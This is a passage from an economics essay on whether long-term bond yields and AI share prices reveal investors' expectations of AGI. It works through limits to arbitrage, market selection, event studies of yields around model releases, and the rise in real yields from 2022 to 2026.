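Prices seem to have reflected secret facts early, within hours in the Challenger case and over several months for lithium. They generally reflected differing interpretations only after public events. This pattern suggests that prices would reflect a laboratory's unreleased results fairly soon if its staff or their friends traded on them, but would reflect the wider case for AGI only once most investors accepted it. The low bond yields of January 2023 would then mainly show how most investors interpreted the public evidence.

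But half a dozen cases are too few to show how often investors should defer to a determined minority, and people remember these cases because the minority was right. The lithium and Challenger cases also became famous because the price pointed to the correct company, and nobody has counted the accidents after which it pointed to the wrong one.

Many minorities have been wrong, including one that also bet against government bonds. From the 1990s onwards, a series of hedge funds concluded from public figures that Japan was borrowing far too much, and shorted its bonds because they expected yields to rise. The ten-year yield instead fell from about 3% in 1996 to below zero in 2016, and traders came to call the bet the widow-maker. The investors who bought the bonds from the hedge funds were right not to learn from them.

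## Whether a believer can profit before AGI arrives

If yields had risen, the funds that shorted Japanese government bonds could have bought the bonds back at a lower price and spent the difference. Someone who shorts bonds because she expects AGI faces the further risk that money will be useless by the time events prove her right. If she cannot profit from her belief, she has no reason to trade on it, and prices will not reflect it.

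### Money that arrives too late

A reply to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023 illustrates the problem by describing an imaginary machine that pays its owner $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then the owner is dead, or so rich that $100 makes no difference. So nobody should buy the machine from her the day before, or at any earlier date, unless they hope to sell it to somebody who hasn't realized this.

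Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive within thirty years should not want to own a thirty-year bond, because it repays her after AGI arrives, when she expects to have less use for the money. For the same reason, Chow and colleagues expect yields to be high if investors believe in AGI. But according to the reply, she gains nothing by correcting the price for everyone else, and would do better to spend a bit more and take more holidays.

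Spending money sooner may not help a believer much. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined someone with $5 million to spend over fifty years, who learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. With logarithmic utility, she should raise her spending from $100,000 a year to about $182,000, then live on $91,000 a year if the world survives. This helps her only about as much as having 3% more money. If she had to pay interest to spend the money sooner, she probably wouldn't bother. So believers could in theory move yields by spending their wealth quickly, but they have little reason to do so.

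The incentives of professional investors may be no better. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an appendix on why they don't use share prices. A commenter there, who admitted knowing little about the subject, pointed out that funds pay analysts to find shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their money now. The commenter concluded that the efficient market hypothesis might hold for share prices but not for interest rates.

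A bond trader could profit from knowing how likely a bond's payment is to be useless. A 1% chance takes about 1% off the bond's price, and a 10% chance takes off 10%. If the price reflected a 1% chance, and she knew that the true figure was 10% and that other traders would discover this by next year, she could make about 9% by shorting the bond. But she has no idea when they will discover it.

Chow and colleagues answer the whole objection by arguing that a believer can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, which may happen years before AGI arrives. The April 2023 reply calls this almost correct, but argues that interest rates would rise only if something like tens of millions of people started saving less. The bet would then pay off only if ordinary savers realized that AGI was coming, did so while the winner still had time to enjoy her money, and responded by saving less.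 People who feared for their jobs might save more instead.

The claim about tens of millions of savers seems too strong, since real yields rose by two percentage points in 2022 for reasons that had little to do with how much households wanted to save. Timing is a more serious problem for a believer. If other investors realised only a week before the end of the world, as another commenter noted, a hundred billion dollars would buy her little of use, though her losses wouldn't matter in that case either. If she thinks money will be worthless after AGI, she should ignore her returns after that point and consider only whether other investors are likely to share her view before it arrives, and how much she can afford to lose if nothing happens for decades.

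Carl Shulman rejected the premise that money stops mattering. He wrote that he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, mostly through shares, because they put some weight on futures in which property rights survive. He also argued that governments trying to build AGI would need computing power and talent, and so would have reason to promise later payment to the people who supplied them. The reply's author then conceded that the argument covered only extinction and broadly shared explosive growth. In Chen's model, money even becomes more valuable to the typical investor, and if she expects to lose enough from AI, she wants to buy more AI shares at any price.

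### Shorting a thirty-year bond

The thirty-year US real yield was 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. At a yield of 3.2%, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100 in thirty years costs $38.87. If investors came to believe Ajeya Cotra's timelines and the yield jumped to 6%, the price would drop to $17.41. A short seller would make $21.46, or 55% of the sale price. Actual TIPS also pay interest before maturity, so their prices are somewhat less sensitive to changes in yield.

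While the yield stays at 3.2%, she loses money, because the bond's value rises by 3.2% a year after inflation as the payment date approaches. If she invests the money from the sale in three-month Treasury bills, she earns only about 0.5% a year after inflation. The bills paid 4.26% in November 2026 and inflation was 3.7%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an earlier report in the same series. The table assumes the yield stays at 3.2% until it jumps to 6%, and shows how her profit depends on when the jump happens. It leaves out the fee for borrowing the bond.

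| Years until the yield jumps | Cost of buying the bond back | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17.41 | 55% |
| 5 | $23.30 | 43% |
| 10 | $31.18 | 25% |
| 15 | $41.73 | 0% |
| 20 | $55.84 | −33% |

She could keep the potential gain at the full 55% by replacing the bond each year with a new thirty-year one. Each year without a jump in yields would cost her about 2.7% of the position, so she would break even on average if the chance of a jump were 4.6% a year. If inflation fell to the roughly 2.2% that bond prices imply, and bills still paid 4.26%, the yearly cost would be about 1.2%.

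Chow and colleagues gave a larger estimate, that a fund of long-dated TIPS would lose 60% of its value if rates rose by three points. They multiplied the rise by the fund's sensitivity to a small change in rates, and acknowledged that a full calculation would account for this sensitivity shrinking as rates rise. Doing so reduces the loss to about 45%. Fees for borrowing the fund's shares could take much of a short seller's profit. A commenter who looked into the trade in 2023 found that the fees were between 4% and 6.4% a year. Even at 4%, the fees would turn the ten-year gain in the table into a loss.

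The same commenter also tried to bet on higher short-term rates by selling a futures contract for December 2032. He spent nearly two months lowering his price, found no buyer, and concluded that nobody was paying attention to that contract. He eventually traded contracts for 2029 instead. Although the Treasury market is enormous, some markets for distant interest rates have almost no trading, so their prices are very weak evidence of anyone's expectations.

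A believer's trade can also make money for reasons other than AGI. Someone who shorted a thirty-year inflation-linked bond at the end of 2022, when it yielded 1.6%, would have sold it for $62 and could have bought it back for about $44 in November 2026. But Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes the past year's rise in long-term yields to government deficits. Tipswatch (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, attributes it mostly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with heavy government and corporate borrowing. If these explanations are right, the short seller made money without other investors coming to share her view of AI.

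A believer who bets on rising yields can be right about AGI and still lose money. In Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution reported, yields fall slightly when investors expect AGI. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks.

### Why the trade stays small

Suppose a believer sees a 10% chance each year that other investors will come to share her view and the yield will jump to 6%. If she has logarithmic utility and nothing else moves the price, she should short bonds worth slightly more than twice her wealth. But a change of 0.8 percentage points in the yield, which is not unusual over a year, moves the price by 20% to 25%. If the price also has an equal chance of rising or falling by 25% in every ordinary year, she should short bonds worth only about 37% of her wealth. Believers with $1 trillion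 in total, as in Shulman's hypothetical, would then short $370 billion of bonds, or 1.3% of the $28.9 trillion in marketable Treasury debt, and probably less, since they prefer shares.

An investor who takes a larger position risks having her broker close it before she can profit. If she puts up $100 as collateral and shorts $300 of the bond, a one-percentage-point fall in the yield raises the bond's price by 34%, and she loses all her collateral. Her broker would demand more collateral well before that and, if she could not provide it, would buy back the bonds to close the position. She would then gain nothing even if the yield rose to 6% the following month.

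A homeowner with a thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage gains when long-term rates rise, and the bank can't demand extra collateral when they fall. Shulman said investors who expected AGI found such loans attractive. But a bank lends only up to some fraction of a house's value, and it won't make large unsecured loans to somebody who expects the world to end before repayment is due.

Investors with more money usually manage it for others. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows why this makes them less able to correct prices. Their clients can't judge the reasoning behind a trade, so they judge the manager by recent results. Suppose a fund is short one dollar of thirty-year bonds for every dollar it manages, and the real yield falls from 3.2% to 2.7%. The fund loses about 16%. The trade is now more attractive, because a jump to 6% would bring a gain of 61% instead of 55%. But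 if a third of the clients withdraw, the manager has to buy back a third of the bonds, which pushes their price further above what she thinks they are worth. A manager who foresees this will start with a smaller position.

Hedge funds commit huge sums to mispriced Treasuries when they know how the trade will end. Mint's *Hedge funds are piling into the $30 trillion US Treasury market* (2026) reports that they held about $2 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2025. An analyst quoted in the article says most of the bets they make with borrowed money exploit tiny gaps between the prices of a bond and a futures contract on it. These gaps close when the contract expires, usually within months, so lenders will finance a very large position. Even so, funds had to abandon such trades in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve stepped in to steady the market. A bet on AGI has no expiry date, and lenders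 would be much less willing to finance it.

Other traders' moods add to the risk. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes two assets that pay exactly the same income. One has a fixed price, while the price of the other depends on how optimistic some badly informed traders are. Better-informed traders know the two are worth the same, but they may have to sell before the others calm down, so they limit their bets and the price difference persists. The badly informed traders can even earn more on average than the better-informed ones, because they take on more of the risk that their own moods create.

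Short sellers of Treasuries lost money in the autumn of 2026 when investors became worried. According to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026), ten-year yields fell by about 17 basis points in one week, when worries about leading AI companies brought the Nasdaq 100 share index down 5.5%. If the thirty-year real yield had fallen by as much, the bond in the example would have gained 5%, and a believer who had shorted it and also owned AI shares would have lost on both. Bloomberg's *Treasuries’ Big Short Sets Up ‘Pain Trade’ as Haven Bid Ramps Up* describes investors buying Treasuries in November after reports that a classified network at the National Security Agency was down, following outages at Microsoft and several banks. Even if a dangerously capable AI had caused the outages, someone who had shorted Treasuries because they expected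 AGI would have lost money that day.

Believers also have reason to wait for each other. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models traders who discover one after another that an asset is overpriced. The price falls only once enough of them have sold, and none of them knows how many others have already noticed. So they hold on for a while, and the asset can stay overpriced long after all of them know that it is. Similarly, a believer who thinks that others will short bonds in ten years saves about 24% of the position by staying out for the first nine. If most believers reason this way, hardly any of them are short now.

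In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a public event can end the waiting even if it reveals little new information, because everyone sees it at the same time and expects the others to act. The Citrini essay may have had this effect on the share market, if it caused the fall that followed.

### Whether correct forecasters end up with the money

Even if believers have too little money to move prices today, they might gain enough later. People who forecast well should win money from people who forecast badly, until prices mostly reflect the views of the good forecasters. Economists call this market selection.

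The earlier contract that pays $1 if an event happens shows how fast this works. With logarithmic utility, a trader who gives the event a probability *q* and buys at a price π ends up with

- q/π times her wealth if the event happens;
- (1 − q)/(1 − π) times her wealth if it does not.

Everyone faces the same price, so it cancels out when comparing two groups. Suppose believers think an event is 60% likely and everyone else thinks it is 30% likely. If it happens, believers' wealth doubles relative to everyone else's. If it doesn't, their relative wealth falls to 40/70, or 57%, of what it was. In the table, believers start with 2% of all wealth and go through five such events, all of which happen.

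| Events so far | Believers' share of wealth | Price of the next contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 30.6 cents |
| 1 | 3.9% | 31.2 cents |
| 2 | 7.5% | 32.3 cents |
| 3 | 14.0% | 34.2 cents |
| 4 | 24.6% | 37.4 cents |
| 5 | 39.5% | 41.9 cents |

The believers need luck to get rich this fast. If their 60% estimate is correct, the chance that all five events happen is only about 8%. If three of the five happen, which is the most likely result, their share grows from 2% to only about 5%. At the average rate of growth, they would need about 18 events to reach 40%.

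Blume and Easley analysed this kind of selection in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that this selection doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, as long as traders choose how much to save, are equally patient, and can bet on everything that might happen. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley found that traders with correct beliefs can lose out if there are events that nobody can bet on. Their main result also assumes that the size of the economy stays within fixed limits, an assumption that fits 30% growth poorly.

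The condition about patience matters because a believer who expects money to become useless has reason to spend it faster, which leaves her less for the next bet. Suppose there is one bet a year with the odds in the table. Believers who spend at the same rate as everyone else would typically need about 20 years to go from 2% of all wealth to half. If believers spend 11% of their wealth each year and everyone else spends 1%, they would need about 45 years.

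Traders with mistaken beliefs can also affect prices even after losing nearly all their money, as Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) found in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*. For example, someone who exaggerates the chance of an economic disaster may lose money in most years but own much of what pays off in a disaster. Because a dollar would be so valuable to people in that disaster, her holdings still affect prices today. Sceptics about AGI could similarly keep some influence over bond yields after losing most of their wealth, if they were the ones holding bonds as protection against a bad outcome.

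### Chip demand and the arrival of AGI

Market selection works reasonably well for chip demand. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, so investors who correctly expect higher demand than others can profit within months, while money is still useful, and then bet again.

By contrast, believers who bet on the arrival of AGI itself lose wealth relative to everyone else until it arrives. Suppose a contract each year pays out if AGI arrives that year, and believers think the chance is 10% while everyone else thinks it is 1%. Each year without AGI cuts the believers' relative wealth to 90/99, or 91%, of its previous level. After ten such years, their share of total wealth has fallen from 2% to about 0.8%. Anyone looking at their record would think they were bad forecasters, although ten years without AGI would happen more than a third of the time even if their 10% was exactly right. In the year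 AGI arrives, their relative wealth rises tenfold, but if they were right about what AGI does to the value of money, they have no use for it.

Believers can profit before AGI arrives by betting on chips, as Shulman recommended, but the profit would come from being right about chips. In his interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin said it was quite plausible that AI companies would make a lot of money and keep growing very fast without economic growth reaching 30%. In that case, many chip investors would be rich even though they had wrongly believed that transformative AI was imminent. Chip investors' success is some evidence that they understand AI progress, but it has not tested their views on extinction or explosive growth.

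Even very large profits on chip stocks are small compared with the bond market. Another commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues put Nvidia's value at about $400 billion, and by the end of October 2025 it was $5 trillion. Believers who had owned a quarter of the company throughout would have turned $100 billion into $1.25 trillion, which is still less than 0.3% of the world's total wealth.

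### How long a correct minority could stay invisible

In the earlier bond example, believers who accounted for 20% of consumption raised the thirty-year yield by only about 70 basis points, too little for anyone to attribute to AI. So if believers spend in proportion to their wealth, they could hold up to a fifth of all wealth without anyone being able to tell from bond yields.

Believers who start with 2% of all wealth would typically need about 13 bets like those in the table to reach 20%. If they start with Shulman's $1 trillion, about 0.2% of the world's wealth, they would need about 25. Chip companies report four times a year, but investors don't disagree as widely as 60% against 30% about every report, so one or two bets of this size a year seems more realistic. At that rate, a minority that was right about AI could have no visible effect on bond yields for 7 to 25 years. Clients who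 noticed its record might shorten that time by giving it more money to manage, but they could also withdraw the money after a bad year. The minority would affect chip share prices sooner, because the market for those shares is smaller and believers concentrate their money there.

These rough estimates suggest that market selection is too slow to help much if AGI is less than ten years away. Bond yields would then probably give advance warning only if investors who are now sceptical changed their minds.

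## What bond yields have done since 2022

If sceptical investors had begun to take AGI seriously, bond yields should have moved when news about AI arrived. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around such news, whereas the formula that Chow and colleagues used predicts a rise when news makes explosive growth or extinction seem more likely. Yields have risen a lot over the whole period since 2022, but economists disagree about why.

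### Yields around new AI models

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The two economists chose these companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, and repeated the measurement with 30 days on either side.

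On average yields fell, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders often get early access. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Yields often change by 10 basis points for no obvious reason, so the economists had to check whether chance could explain the result. They first used a permutation test, in which they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and measured how yields changed around those days. They did this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produce a change as large as the real one. The test assumes that, within a given year, laboratories are equally likely to release a model on any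 trading day.

That assumption fails if one laboratory's release prompts the others to hurry theirs. The second test, called a time-shift test, avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The releases keep their real spacing but line up with the wrong yields. This test assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so the economists had to drop the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

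Anyone who checks a dozen bonds will probably find a striking change in one of them by luck. To correct for this, the economists compared the largest change among all the bonds with the largest change in each random or shifted trial. The table gives the corrected p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
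|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier (17) | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AGI forecast moved later (13) | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AGI forecast moved later (13) | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is moderate at best. Only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the economists' rule, a reader with no prior reason to prefer the shorter window should double the smaller p-value for each test, which gives 0.078 and 0.160.

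The evidence is stronger when the releases are sorted by how forecasts on Metaculus moved. These forecasts are of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. Yields fell around the 17 releases where the median forecast moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13, where it moved later.

Yields also tended to move more around releases with larger forecast changes. The economists ranked the releases by forecast change and by yield change, then compared the two rankings. For the ten-year TIPS yield, the correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. With a window of 30 days on either side of each release, the correlation dropped to 0.22 and was no longer significant.

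If signs of faster progress lower yields, signs of slower progress should raise them. But yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news for AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. In a separate Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. However, nearly all of this change happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise.

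Other news could have produced the pattern. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date barely changes the result, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. For long maturities, the result holds when the economists control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

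A harder problem is that releases have become so frequent that the periods around them overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and all but about nine of that year's trading days are within 15 trading days of a release. To separate the releases, the economists assume that each has the same effect on yields and that the effects of nearby releases add up. They admit this is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

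### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, meaning the laboratories keep their inner workings private. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. His list has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, the latter including models from Meta (Llama) and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

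He also found that long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around closed releases, using 15 trading days on either side. They rose by about the same amount around open releases, so the average change across all 47 models was about zero. The rise was less certain than the fall, and in some tests he could not clearly distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that yields respond to beliefs about when AGI will arrive, because open and closed models use similar technology and Björkegren found that Metaculus forecasts shifted in much the same way around releases of both. He also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases where the forecast moved earlier and those where it moved later. That comparison gave Andrews and Farboodi their strongest result.

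He suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI. A better closed model mostly benefits one company and its shareholders, while an open one might lead thousands of firms to borrow money to build their own systems, which would push yields up. Release dates may also just happen to coincide with other market movements.

Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open. Yields still fell around the releases where the forecast moved to an earlier date, but the result was less statistically significant. The two studies use different lists of models and cover slightly different periods. With so few releases, either finding could change within a year or two.

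### What the falls would mean

Andrews and Farboodi translate the falls into beliefs with a version of the interest-rate formula, r = ρ + d + γg. They use the real rates that investors set today for loans starting in ten years, by which time AI might have affected growth. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If γ is 2, this fall could mean that investors lowered the consumption growth they expected, *g*, by 0.049 points a year. It could instead mean that they lowered the yearly chance of either extinction or limitless abundance, *d*, by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the most distant rates by more than the nearer ones, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that.

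Over all 30 releases, these small changes would add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth, or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. For that chance to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have started with at least a 2.93% chance. With the 1% impatience, 2% growth and γ of 1 in the 2023 post, the real rate would then have been about 5.9% in late 2022, when it was actually about 1.5%. The growth version has a similar problem. With a γ of 0.53, the average that Chow and colleagues estimated, expected growth would have fallen by about 5.5 points, which is more than the economy's normal growth rate. Investors might have revised their beliefs back up between releases, but then the falls around releases would be weak evidence of where those beliefs ended up.

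The economists call their estimates surprisingly large and their model's assumptions implausible. They also show that a lower chance of extinction or abundance cannot be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS around releases, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

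The models described earlier, in which good news about AI lowers yields, might fit better. Andrews and Farboodi checked one of these explanations, that faster growth makes government debt safer. If that explanation were right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper. But the price of five-year insurance showed no clear pattern, even though five-year yields fell.

The results are fairly good evidence that some AI news matters to bond investors, and weaker evidence about what they think it means. The economists conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But an investor who expected nothing like an industrial revolution would also buy long-term bonds if she thought a new model would slightly reduce companies' costs, and so allow the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates lower.

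### Who changed their minds

An event study can detect a change in investors' average belief. Like a single price, it cannot show whether a few investors changed their minds a lot or many changed them a little.

The size of the falls makes a very small minority an unlikely cause. In the earlier bond example, people with 2% of consumption who were certain that money would soon be worthless raised the thirty-year yield by only about 7 basis points. By the same formula, they would raise the ten-year yield by about 20. If they all gave up the belief, yields would fall by only those amounts. Falls of about 10 basis points around each of 30 releases are much too large to come from such a group. Its members would also presumably become more convinced when a better model appeared, which should push yields up. So if AI releases did cause the falls, investors with far more money than this group must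 have been responding.

Trading volume could in principle also help show whether a few investors changed their minds or most of them did. When a few change their minds, they have to trade with the rest, whereas prices can move without any trading if everyone changes their mind together. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change in Treasury trading around AI model releases. That fits a widely shared change of view, but so many Treasury bonds trade on a normal day that a small group's trades would be hard to detect.

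### The rise in real yields

Yields have moved much more overall than they have around releases. The table shows the thirty-year real yield. The figures up to May 2026 are monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), which uses Federal Reserve data. The August figure comes from a Treasury auction that Tipswatch reported, and the November figure is the market yield given in *US-Anleihen*.

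| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | −0.42% |
| January 2023 | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| December 2023 | 1.95% |
| December 2025 | 2.58% |
| March 2026 | 2.62% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |
| 20 August 2026 | 2.97% |
| 23 November 2026 | 3.19% |

The 2.75% that Halperin quoted on 31 March 2026 was for a single day, slightly above that month's average. The August auction produced the highest yield on a new or reopened thirty-year TIPS since October 2001. By 3 December the yield on ordinary thirty-year bonds was 5.40% (More 2026, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*). About 2.2 percentage points of the ordinary yield had recently been compensation for inflation, so the real yield was probably still about 3.2%.

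Ten-year real yields rose even faster in 2026. The Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 1.896% in March (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 1.896%*) and at 2.903% on 19 November, the highest yield at a ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026).

The November result probably overstates the real interest rate a little. Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.05% at the time, implying that investors expected average inflation of only 2.15%, although prices had risen by 3.8% over the previous year. *US-Anleihen* reports that Enna, who writes Tipswatch, considered 2.15% highly unlikely as a forecast and blamed that week's turbulent markets. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, so nervous investors may demand a higher yield to hold them. Four days later the ten-year real yield had dropped to 2.78%.

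Between January 2023 and November 2026, the thirty-year real yield rose by almost 1.8 percentage points. If AI were the only cause, Chow and colleagues' 2023 model would imply that investors' estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043 had risen from zero to between 20% and 45%.

But the timing fits this poorly. More than half of the rise had happened by October 2023. Twenty-six of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 model release dates fell between then and December 2025, when the yield was only 0.1 points higher than in October 2023. October 2023 was a temporary peak, and the rise is about 0.6 points if measured from December 2023 instead. Even so, the yield rose faster in the first ten months of 2023 than in the next two years.

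### Central bank policy

Tipswatch blamed inflation caused by the war in Iran for most of the rise in yields during 2026. That inflation also led the Federal Reserve to start raising interest rates in September. According to Bloomberg's *Big Banks See Treasury Rebound in 2027 as Fed Concludes Hikes* (2026), ordinary ten-year yields went as high as 5.36%, and in early December traders expected three more rate increases by the following summer.

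Investors' expectations of long-run inflation barely rose. The inflation rate implied by thirty-year bonds had stayed between about 2.2% and 2.3% for two years, according to Tipswatch. So if the war raised yields, it did so mostly by making investors expect higher real rates or demand more compensation for holding long-term bonds.

Monetary policy affects short-term rates most directly, and a long-term yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect, plus some compensation for risk. If investors came to expect real short-term rates to be one percentage point higher for the next five years, the ten-year yield should rise by half a point and the thirty-year yield by a sixth of a point. Between March and 23 November 2026, they rose by about 0.9 and 0.6 points, so such a change in expectations would leave roughly 0.4 points of each rise unexplained.

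The implied real rate for 2036 to 2056, calculated the same way, rose from roughly 3.0% in March to 3.4% in November. Rate decisions in 2026 should have little effect on rates that far ahead, and a belief in explosive growth during the 2030s should show up most clearly there.

A convinced minority would also raise the ten-year yield by more than the thirty-year yield, so this pattern does not rule one out. In the earlier model, where believers see a 10% chance each year that money stops mattering, a rise of 0.9 points in the ten-year yield would require new believers who account for about 13% of all consumption. The thirty-year yield would then rise by about 0.45 points, which is not far from the actual rise. But it would be surprising if so many people had come to expect this within eight months without bond analysts noticing. The banks whose forecasts Bloomberg collected discussed oil,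 tariffs, the Federal Reserve and the supply of bonds.

### Government deficits and borrowing by AI companies

Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in yields and doubts that borrowing by large technology companies explains it. Companies as a whole are borrowing much less, relative to their saving, than they did during the internet boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

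An announcement in August 2026 shows that the supply of government bonds affects yields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and rely more on short-term borrowing. Thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points, Tipswatch reports, although the extra purchases came to only about $2 billion a week. That drop was nearly as large as the one around a typical AI release.

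Government deficits have little to do with expectations of AGI, while technology companies may borrow heavily because their managers expect it. Those managers could then raise bond yields without owning or shorting any bonds, even if they are a small minority. But the rise in yields would reflect how much the companies borrow, and they would borrow just as much if they only expected good profits from office software.

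### The AI scares of October and November 2026

If AI has been holding yields up, they should fall when investors lose confidence in it. On 15 October 2026, ordinary ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points and thirty-year yields by 10, even though two inflation reports that day were higher than expected, which would normally push yields up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked the fall to doubts about whether data centres would pay for themselves. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 but would probably earn only $3.6 trillion.

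Yardeni thinks this supports the view that yields had risen mainly because of faster economic growth, measured before subtracting inflation. AI investment had become a major source of that growth, so yields fell when investors began to doubt it. However, yields would also fall if investors expected AI companies to borrow less or wanted somewhere safe to put their money. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) described the reverse on 1 December, when demand for safe assets weakened and yields rose after share prices had recovered.

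AI shares fell sharply again in the first week of November, after the midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules on AI and data centres. Brooks calls this sell-off the "perfect natural experiment" and says it had essentially no effect on yields. He argues that long-term yields should have fallen if AI had been pushing them up.

In his own account, two-year and ten-year yields fell that week. The ten-year yield reached its lowest point of the month, 4.84%, on 5 November, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). But the yield that investors set for a ten-year loan starting in ten years' time did not fall. He thinks AI's effect on long-term yields should have been visible in this distant yield.

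In the October scare, by contrast, ten-year and thirty-year yields fell by about the same amount, so the yield for the distant years must have fallen too, by roughly 10 basis points. A single day or week is too short to settle the question for either episode. The November sell-off also followed an election, which could have changed investors' expectations about government borrowing. On 6 November the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, when analysts had expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 5 basis points.

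If investors had been expecting AGI in the 2030s, the threat of stricter rules should have lowered yields for those years, because the rules might delay it. Those yields held steady in November, which is weak evidence that few investors expected it. The October scare is even less informative about AGI. One company's trouble paying its lenders is no reason to stop expecting AGI by 2035, and investors can worry that a slump in data-centre construction will slow the economy without ever having thought about AGI.

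Yields therefore seem to have fallen both when laboratories released better models and when investors doubted that AI would make money. These are different kinds of news, so the two findings can both be right. But nobody can tell from a fall in yields whether investors have become more or less hopeful about AI.

Real yields were also higher during an earlier technology boom. In January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, ten-year TIPS yielded 4.41%, according to *US-Anleihen*, 1.5 percentage points more than at the November 2026 auction. TIPS were then new and thinly traded, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The economy was growing by about 4% a year.

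## What the share prices of chip, cloud and AI companies imply

Carl Shulman expected belief in rapid AI progress to raise the prices of chip, cloud and AI shares before it moved bond yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish considered using share prices for their 2023 argument, but decided that trying to extract expectations about AI from those prices was "simply futile". They may disagree less than it seems, since Shulman was asking what a believer should buy and the economists were asking what one can infer from prices.

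### Why AGI might not raise share prices

AGI could raise the profits that shareholders expect, but it could also raise the interest rate, which makes distant profits worth less today. For the market as a whole, suppose that dividends D grow at the same rate *g* as the economy forever. The price is then D/(r − g), and substituting the earlier formula for the interest rate, without risk, gives

price = D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

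With 1% impatience and a γ of 1, shares cost 100 times their dividends however fast the economy grows. With a γ of 2, they cost 33 times their dividends at 2% growth and only about 3 times at 30% growth. With a γ below 1, faster growth raises prices, though the economists' appendix states this condition backwards. The economists cite John Cochrane's view that faster growth lowers share prices in practice, but their later estimates of γ averaged 0.53, which implies that faster growth raises them.

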